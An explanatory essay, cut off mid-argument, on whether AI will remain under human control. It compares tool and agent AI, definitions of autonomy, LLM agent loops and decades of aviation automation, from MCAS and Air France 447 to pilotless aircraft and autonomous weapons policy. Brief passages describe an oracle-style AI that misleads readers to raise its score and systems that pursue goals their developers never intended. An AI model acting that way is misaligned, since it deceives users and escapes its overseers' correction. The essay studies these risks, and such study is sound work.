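# Will AI stay under human control? The aircraft analogy and the case that tools are easier to build than independent agents

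## What counts as a tool, an agent, autonomy and control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought. Some AI systems only give answers, such as a translation or a route on a map, while others act, for example by driving a car, trading shares or editing files on a computer. Human control over an AI system is people's ability to set its goals, understand what it is doing, and correct or stop it in time.

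Writers on AI disagree about how long people will control it. Some argue that aircraft have become more and more automated while people still decide where they fly, and that obedient machines are easier to build than independent ones. Others reply that people will still build machines that need no supervision, because such machines are worth more. Both sides use the words "tool", "agent", "autonomy" and "control", but often mean different things by them.

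The central claim has three versions. The first is a prediction that AI will stay under human control. The second is the weaker claim that it can, meaning that engineers know, or could learn, how to build capable systems that people can still direct. The third is that it should, whatever is likely to happen.

The prediction that AI will stay under human control can come true only if control is feasible. Showing that control is feasible or desirable, however, does not show that people will keep it. A company that demonstrates an obedient AI shows that one can be built, but its competitors may still sell something else. Arguments for keeping control matter most where people are likely to lose it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, for instance, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) reject full autonomy for any AI whose effects are not contained and whose abilities are not limited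 and reliably aligned with human aims. This is a reason for caution, but developers may still give such systems full autonomy.

### Two short procedures

The best-known distinction between tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described each kind of system as a two-step procedure.

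A tool:

1. Calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given the data D.
2. Show a person A, with its likely results and the other actions that score well.

An agent:

1. Calculate which action A would score highest on P, given D.
2. Carry out A.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, where A is a route, P combines things like distance and likely traffic, and D is the software's data about the roads. The program displays the best-scoring route, and a driver who dislikes it can change a setting or ignore the route.

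A tool and an agent can do the same calculation, so a system does not become an agent just by getting more intelligent. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating a result from acting on it in nearly all modern software, and he argued that tools are the natural default. Some replied that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that this called for security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent, which in effect concedes that people may not build only tools even if tools are feasible.

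The definition depends heavily on the word "show". In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Armstrong pointed out that a very capable system's best plan would look more like a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send than a plain sentence. The person choosing would depend on the system's own summary of where those steps lead. If the summary is bad, the person approves something without knowing what it is. Armstrong was imagining a superintelligent planner, and the worry hardly applies to a route on a map, but it does show that a tool keeps people in control only while they can understand its output.

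Present-day systems seldom contain an explicit P, but the distinction still applies. Tool AI produces answers or plans, and people decide whether to act on them. Agent AI acts towards a goal without a person approving each action.

### Tools and oracles

An oracle, in this literature, is a question-answering AI that its makers keep confined, so that it affects the world only through its answers. Karnofsky distinguished oracles from tools, despite the resemblance. The oracles he had read about either had goals of their own and were kept confined, or had been carefully designed with a standing goal of being helpful. A tool in his sense has no standing goal, so it doesn't need to be confined. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute rejected the distinction in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), where he classed Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

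Commenters on Armstrong's post came closer to a usable test, which is to ask what a program's score measures. A tool ranks plans by what would happen if someone carried them out. If a program instead ranks its possible answers by what will happen once someone reads them, the reader's reaction counts towards the score, so a misleading answer can beat an honest one and displaying a plan becomes a way of acting. An oracle whose score also depends on future questions has a similar problem. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among the known difficulties that its answers might steer users towards easy and useless questions. Steering users this way would not raise the score of a program that only reports the best plan for the current question.

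### Four things called autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and finds no standard definition of "agent". It quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's competitor Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and controls how it does the task. Both companies leave the choice of task to the user. In an older definition by Franklin and Graesser (1997), one of seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, an autonomous agent instead acts "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda". Two people who agree on every fact about a coding assistant could therefore still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they use different definitions.

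The trouble lies mostly in "autonomy", which runs together at least four things.

One form of autonomy is choosing how to reach a result that a person has specified, as a chess program does when it picks a move.

Autonomy can also mean acting without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. It treats the level as a design decision, since the same model with the same software can be set up to ask before every step or never ask. A highly autonomous system also need not be powerful. The paper's example is a program that can use only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background all day.

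Autonomy can also mean persistence, or how long a system keeps running. Roboticists often use the word this way. A thermostat is highly persistent because it runs for years without anyone's approval, though it makes almost no choices.

The fourth is having goals that nobody assigned. The philosopher Michael Wheeler separates this from the milder case in which people cede control within some domain, as they do to a self-driving car. In *Autonomy*, he argues that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. But a system would probably be dangerous even without a life-plan if it had one fixed goal that its makers never intended and could not remove.

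*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that several authors use another definition of autonomy, from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. Under this definition, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning. A chess program that taught itself is therefore more autonomous than one with hand-written rules, even though both only play chess.

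Calling a system "autonomous" is not very informative unless the writer also says what the system decides for itself, which could be the means, the timing of its actions, or the goal. Evidence that a system decides a great deal about the means for hours at a time does not show that it decides anything about the goal.

### Automation and control as two scales

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to treating automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale, where more of one means less of the other. The classic example is a ten-level list that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human. The six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars follow the same pattern.

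Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single line from human control to automation with two separate axes. A bicycle or a piano is high on human control and low on automation. An airbag or a pacemaker is the reverse, because it must act before anyone could intervene. A mousetrap is low on both. For complicated tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both. With a digital camera, for example, the photographer picks the subject and the moment, while the software handles focus and exposure and steadies the image. The photographer gives up dozens of small decisions and is more likely to get the picture they wanted.

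People and machines can also divide work by timescale. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) describes NASA's Mars rovers, which steer around obstacles by themselves while controllers on Earth choose where to explore over the longer term.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel appear to contradict him outright, since they hold that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. But the two positions mostly use different meanings of control. The trade-off is true almost by definition if control means how often a person steps in, but the camera and the rover are counterexamples if it means that people get the outcome they chose and can overrule the machine. They show that autonomy and control can rise together in some designs, but not that they will in all. Speed is the obvious threat to this second kind of control. *Human-controllable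 AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader has time to use their formal authority to intervene.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the newest agents are built around a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including text that takes knowledge or reasoning to continue.

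A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the system observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and adjusts to collect more reward over time. It can earn reward by winning a game, writing code that passes a test, or getting a favourable rating for a conversation. Developers choose what to reward but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so the system can end up pursuing something they did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment.

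The finished model still only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what OpenAI adds to make its coding agent, Codex. An ordinary program sends the model the user's request and a list of software tools, which are functions the program can run for the model, such as running a command or searching the web. This sense of "tool" is unrelated to "tool AI". The model outputs either a message for the user or a request to run one of the functions. After a request, the program runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model produces a message for the user, who then decides what to do next.

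Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The guide reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if developers have fixed the order of steps in code. It also recommends pausing for human feedback and limiting how many times the loop runs.

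This loop still contains Karnofsky's two steps. The model proposes an action, and a separate program executes it. That program could just as easily wait for a person's approval first. Codex gives the model a list of the folders it may write to and instructions on when to seek permission for a command. Changing a setting can move such a system from agent towards tool.

### Five systems compared

| System | What it decides | Does a person approve each action? | Who sets the goal | Kind |
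|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The route to suggest | Yes; the driver does the driving | The traveller | Tool AI |
| Chess program | The move | Yes in analysis; no when it plays a game itself | Its programmers, through the rules of chess | Either, depending on the mode |
| Autopilot | Control movements that hold a set course | No | The pilots | Agent AI, directed |
| Driverless taxi | Manoeuvres, their timing and the route | No | The passenger picks the destination, the company the driving policy | Agent AI, directed |
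| Coding agent | Most of how to do the work, some of what to do | Depends on the permissions | The user | Agent AI, directed |

The autopilot counts as an agent under the definition because it acts without approval of each movement, even though it chooses very little. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of Karnofsky's argument, one reader counted as agents a script that checks servers and sends warning emails, and a robot that cleans the living room. Because the label covers systems this simple, it is not by itself a reason for alarm.

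The taxi is much more autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's driverless car a 4 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. They give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, a 3 and an early version of ChatGPT a 2. The car handles traffic without a human driver, but remote staff can help in unusual situations, and the passenger still chooses the destination.

### Agents that people direct

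The autopilot, the taxi and the coding agent are all directed systems because people set their goals and can correct or stop them, no matter how much the systems do on their own. An independent agent, by contrast, pursues goals that its operators did not set and cannot easily change. None of the systems in the table is designed to be an independent agent.

Coding agents are the most informative case because their work is open-ended and there is data on who makes which decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the AI. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each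 instruction led to around ten actions. People with more knowledge of the subject delegated more at a time, with about twelve actions per instruction for experts and five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. This fits Shneiderman's view that automation and human control can increase together.

These figures are limited because an AI model classified the transcripts and the company was studying its own product. The sample also leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the activity and the part where people are least involved. Counting who made the decisions also does not measure whether a person could have stopped the agent when it mattered.

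Much of the dispute about AI and human control depends on what "AI will stay a tool" means. If it means that people will approve every action, coding agents and driverless taxis have already refuted it. If it means that people will keep setting the goals and remain able to intervene, the same systems are evidence for it so far. The spread of agents shows that people let AI decide how and when to act, but critics need a further argument to show that people will also hand over the goals. Optimists who cite obedient agents also need a further argument, because obedience during an afternoon of programming may not carry over to systems that run for months or plan better than the people directing them.

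The line between means and goals is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In Anthropic's data, the AI made about 30% of the planning decisions, which include deciding what counts as finished. Someone who asks an agent for a better website lets it decide what "better" means, and so lets it set a small part of the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity reflects this, since its top grade covers both interpreting underspecified objectives and generating new goals without limit.

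## How pilots and machines share control of aircraft

An airline flight involves decisions at several levels. Someone has to decide whether the flight will go and which route it will take. The aircraft then has to follow that route while staying level and fast enough to keep flying from one second to the next. Over the past century, machines have taken over most of the lower-level work, while people still make most of the higher-level decisions.

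### The layers of flight

| Layer | Who sets the goal | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | The pilots, within the manufacturer's limits | Make constant small corrections |
| Following the route | The pilots, who load it into a computer | Steer, climb, descend and sometimes land |
| Choosing the route | Airline dispatchers, the captain and air traffic controllers | Suggest routes that save time or fuel |
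| Deciding whether to fly | The airline and the captain | Supply forecasts and maintenance data |

The first flying task to be automated was keeping the aircraft stable. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands off the controls, while gyroscopes sensed each tilt and levelled the aircraft. In many newer aircraft, called "fly-by-wire", the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Engineers made the F-16 fighter slightly unstable so that it would turn faster, and it can fly only because its computers keep correcting it.

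A simple autopilot holds a heading, height or speed the pilots have selected. Since the early 1980s airliners have also carried flight management computers. The pilots enter the route as a series of points on the map. The computer then works out an efficient climb, cruising speed and descent, and sends steering commands to the autopilot. To land automatically, the autopilot follows two radio beams from the runway, one marking the centreline and the other the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures the plane's height over the last few feet, and the system raises the nose just before the wheels touch. An airliner first landed this way with paying passengers in 1965, but pilots still make most landings by hand and use the automatic system mainly in fog.

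In an emergency, a machine can choose the destination. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 2020, is for small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. Once a passenger presses a button, the system chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, alerts air traffic control, and lands the plane.

The table leaves out the work of noticing that something has gone wrong. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides an airline crew's job into four tasks: coordinating the flight, moving the aircraft, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. Autopilots and flight management computers do much of the second and third tasks. But contingencies can arise in any part of the job, and an engine fire may force a crew to fly by hand,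 pick a new airport and give up the planned trip within a few minutes.

### David Mindell's case for mixed control

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a qualified pilot, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is rarely the most useful design. In an interview in *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015), he said he based this view on 40 years of examples rather than on first principles. Engineers in spaceflight, undersea exploration and aviation had repeatedly promised fully automated vehicles, he said, yet the most advanced vehicles still had a driver or pilot somewhere in the network.

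The Apollo programme's planners originally expected to automate the Moon missions and carry the astronauts as passengers. Partly because of the astronauts' own views, the crews instead handled many critical functions, including all six landings, with the computer's help. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong saw that the automatic landing was taking him towards a field of boulders, so he switched to a mode in which he tilted the craft and set its rate of descent while the computer managed the engine. Mindell thinks the digital computer let NASA build a less automated spacecraft, nearer to what he calls "the perfect 5" on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan helped devise.

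Undersea exploration followed the same pattern. For decades engineers thought fully automated submersibles would be an advance on dangerous crewed dives. But as underwater communications improved, vehicles that surveyed the sea floor alone became less useful, because submersibles work better with even a little contact with the people monitoring them.

Mindell's third example is the airliner. Pilots manage the automatic systems, make the critical decisions and often steer. They also constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. Mindell thinks this is partly why commercial flying is so safe.

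The history supports Mindell on usefulness, since in each field people got more out of a mixed system than out of the autonomous one engineers had planned. But "somewhere in the network" is a loose test. It covers both a pilot flying by hand and a supervisor watching a screen on another continent, so the human role could shrink a great deal without contradicting him. The submersible example also depends on a communications link, and the argument weakens where the link is slow or an enemy can jam it. Mindell's prediction that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind looks weaker now that taxis with empty front seats are a common sight in Los Angeles, as the columnist Peter Garrison remarks in FLYING's *Pilotless*.

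### Systems that overrule the pilot

Mindell wants a car that does what he wants, and only when he wants it. Some aircraft systems are designed to do the opposite.

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On a fly-by-wire Airbus with its systems working normally, the computers block commands that would take it outside that range. The pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees or load the wings with more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The computers also limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing most of its lift. On Boeing's 777, the controls resist as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

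This protection helped in the accident that people most often cite in favour of human pilots. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger chose to land on the Hudson River, a choice none of the aircraft's computers could have made, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board praised the crew's decisions, including starting a small backup generator early, which kept the envelope protection running. This let Sullenberger fly slowly without stalling, although in the last seconds the computers also held the nose lower than he commanded.

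The same protection can cause an accident if its data are wrong. In October 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas A330 sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. The flight control computers responded by twice pushing the nose down while the aircraft was cruising normally. Australia's Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

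The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force put into service on F-16s in 2014, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This can happen when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, or concentrates on a target and loses track of the ground. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until roughly the last second and a half because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that interfered earlier. Pilots can also override it.

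In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and his F-16 dived below 9,000 feet at more than 600 knots before its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. By early 2019 the system had saved seven F-16 pilots. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a journal article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso asked whether an AI should be able to take control without prior permission to save the aircraft. The US Air Force had already decided that a machine should be able to do so when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

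### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that moved the controls without a command from the crew, with far worse results. Its larger engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX feel like the older models, which also helped airlines avoid expensive simulator training.

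MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack seemed too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight.

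In October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees on Lion Air Flight 610. According to Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset it. The crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the grounding in the United States lasted 20 months.

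The crews could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew had used them on the same aircraft the evening before Flight 610 and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but then could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying.

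The revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

Boeing's engineers chose MCAS's goal and it did what they had programmed, so it was not an independent agent. But the engineers were not on board, and the crews could not work out what MCAS was doing in the time they had. The F-16 system also takes control from the pilot, but pilots know about it, it acts briefly in a situation they would recognise, and they can override it with one hand.

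### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that arises even when automation works well. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. These are usually the hardest parts, and the operator now gets less practice at them.

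*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2024) draws four problems with automation from earlier research. People are bad at watching for rare events, and in a classic study even motivated volunteers struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. A person who has to take over from the machine has been thinking about something else and must first work out what is going on. Skills fade with disuse, including skill at diagnosing faults. People also come to trust the machine too much and may not act until it prompts them. In one of the paper's examples, a China Airlines 747 lost power in an engine in 1985. The crew relied on the autopilot and became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

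Most of these problems occurred within five minutes on Air France Flight 447. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

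The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mostly needed to hold the nose and the engine power steady until the readings came back, which took about a minute. Instead the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and stalled. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft fell for three and a half minutes and hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

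The BEA's final report, published in 2012, noted that the co-pilots had never had training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Normally the autopilot flew the aircraft at that height, and the computers would have stopped it from stalling. Without that protection, pulling back on the stick was much more dangerous than usual just when the pilots had to take over. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

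Garrison draws the opposite lesson from the crash. In his FLYING column he argues that for every crew that saved an aircraft, several doomed one, and that an AI could practise each rare emergency thousands of times in simulation. He may well be right about a blocked pitot tube, since holding a known nose angle and power setting is easy to program. But his count leaves out flights on which a crew corrected a small fault and nobody wrote a report. If Mindell is right that pilots constantly do this, accident records make them look worse than they are. These records also leave out the crashes that automation prevented, so they can't settle whether pilots or automation would be safer alone.

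Airlines try to limit pilots' loss of skill with simulator sessions in which instructors introduce faults. These sessions prepare pilots only for faults the instructors have thought of, and Air France's pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed only at low altitude.

### Airliners with one pilot

Aircraft makers have asked EASA to consider smaller crews. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One proposal would have one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. A more ambitious proposal would put a single pilot on board for the whole flight.

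Rutten and colleagues examined the cruise proposal using a survey, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that nobody could currently show it to be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. One difficulty is noticing that the lone pilot has fallen ill. In one simulation, a second pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. A second pilot can spot sweating, a change of skin colour or odd inputs, or can ask the other pilot. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a second pilot. Software that looks for illogical commands does not help much during a long cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands.

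A pilot woken to help may not be fully alert at first, since earlier research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews showed no measurable loss of performance from it, but few pilots took part, and some reported trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest. The lone pilot would also have no one to cross-check decisions and could not leave the seat during a shift of about two and a half hours, even though healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

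Much of the difficulty is a lack of evidence. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) overstates the finding in its headline, although its article does say that the decision halts progress on new rules. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. But the technology also cannot yet reliably detect when a pilot is sick, and more documentation would not fix that.

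In September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets certified for two. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, the agency's review found incomplete training records and falsified checks. Of the 14 exemption holders it examined, 13 had already lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citation models approved for a single pilot.

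Both groups in that comparison flew with one pilot, so it shows that older jets built for two pilots did worse with one than jets built for one, not that a second pilot halves the risk. As AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* noted, the FAA also counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, and two groups representing pilots and operators have questioned its process or asked for its data. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told an industry meeting in October that he was open to alternatives involving more training or modified aircraft. According to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, he set the same condition as EASA, that any exemption must give "an equivalent level of safety".

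### Pilotless cargo aircraft and air taxis

Cargo companies are trying to move the pilot from the cockpit to the ground, where the pilot would still supervise the flight. Reliable Robotics, a Californian start-up, has automated a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft, from taxiing to landing. In November 2023 it flew one for about 12 minutes with nobody on board while a pilot supervised from a control centre some 80 kilometres away. In October 2026 AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* reported another demonstration at a city airport under a federal trial programme, although the FAA did not disclose whether a safety pilot was on board.

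The air taxi maker Joby has flown an automated Caravan further, crossing the United States in stages over a month in 2026 and covering 5,148 kilometres (Case, *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*). The aircraft taxied, took off, flew around thunderstorms and landed while the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Another pilot on the ground, at times more than 3,700 kilometres away, stayed in charge, talked to air traffic control and could change the flight plan. Of the layers in the table above, the machine controlled nearly all of the bottom two and some of the third.

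Flying an ordinary trip is therefore no longer the main obstacle for aircraft of this size; according to AGI's *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026), certification is. Reliable's chief executive expects the FAA to approve the company's autopilot, with a pilot still on board, in 18 to 24 months, and flights with an empty cockpit to take at least three years. These dates are the company's hopes rather than FAA deadlines, and some of the standards do not exist yet. In tests reported in AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* (April 2026), the company gathered data for future rules on how uncrewed aircraft should keep clear of other traffic near airports, which a pilot on board does partly by looking out of the window.

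The plans also keep a person responsible for safety. When Reliable's Caravan flies on instruments, a remote pilot has that responsibility and responds to air traffic control, according to Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*. This makes a reliable radio link as important as a reliable autopilot, so the company is building in connections through two satellite networks.

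China has gone furthest in flying passengers without a pilot on board. EHang's pilotless EH216-S is a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 rotors. China's aviation authority has certified its design, production and airworthiness, and in March 2025 gave two operators certificates to fly it. An EHang executive said the aircraft had made over 5,000 passenger flights in the city of Hefei (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*).

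Yet the authority has not let the Hefei operator sell tickets to the public. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reported that EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, blamed a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft. The crash had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft, but it made regulators more cautious about the whole industry. EHang then withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, and in late November *EHang Aktie*, a German article for investors, still described regular paid service as delayed. Hu insists that neither demand nor safety is the problem, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

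The rules are also still being developed. According to EHang (2026), the authority issued training requirements for remote pilots of large uncrewed aircraft only in May, more than a year after it had certified the operators. The flying is also simpler than an airliner's. Africanews' *Japan* (2026) reported that the aircraft carried one passenger 380 metres along a preprogrammed route at a demonstration in Japan in November 2026.

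Public trust may matter more for large airliners. Garrison himself wonders whether anyone would board one without a pilot, though he expects people to get used to the idea through cargo and military flights. So far, regulators have stopped the idea on safety grounds before passengers faced that choice.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Armed forces have moved faster, partly because an uncrewed aircraft puts no pilot at risk. For years, crews on the ground have flown the best-known military drones, such as the American Reaper, by satellite link and decided when to fire. Newer aircraft do more of the flying themselves. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in every round of a simulated dogfight run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The program received exact data on its opponent's position, according to JAPCC's article, while a real aircraft would have to work that out from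 its sensors.

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it cleared General Atomics and Anduril to produce the first ones (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October test in which an F-22 pilot sent broad orders to one of Anduril's jets, and the jet's software chose the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The pilot acted as a commander, much as Mindell would expect.

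A person still decides when to fire. In July an Anduril jet launched a live missile at a simulated target over California's Mojave Desert after a person authorised the shot. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) reported the Air Force's assurance that a human operator always controls weapon release.

That assurance goes further than Pentagon policy requires. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can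 select targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, and an autonomous weapon can select them without further human input. The policy requires testing and review of these weapons but, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the current version came out, bans none of them.

The pressure to loosen human control is strongest where the radio link fails. In Ukraine, jamming cuts many small attack drones off from their pilots, so both sides have fitted some with software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already picked. Jamming has made these drones more autonomous, whereas better communications made Mindell's submersibles more useful under human supervision.

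On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the memorandum set a 90-day deadline and aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

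Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that, days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law. The bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not specify what human judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so an officer who approves each shot and one who approves a whole mission in advance could both claim to have exercised it.

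## Whether the aircraft analogy applies to AI

People who expect AI to stay under human control borrow three arguments from aviation. The first is about which decisions machines take over, the second is about whether systems that combine people and machines work better than autonomous ones, and the third is about how a dangerous technology becomes safe. Each argument assumes that AI resembles aircraft in a different way, so they have to be judged separately.

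### People keep choosing the destination

The way pilots and machines divide the work of flying suggests an argument about AI:

1. As aviation automated, machines took over the means of flying, while people kept the decisions about where aircraft go and whether they fly.
2. Other work also divides into tactical decisions, about how to do something, and strategic decisions, about what to do.
3. Organisations gain a lot by giving machines the tactical decisions, but gain little and risk a lot by giving them the strategic ones.
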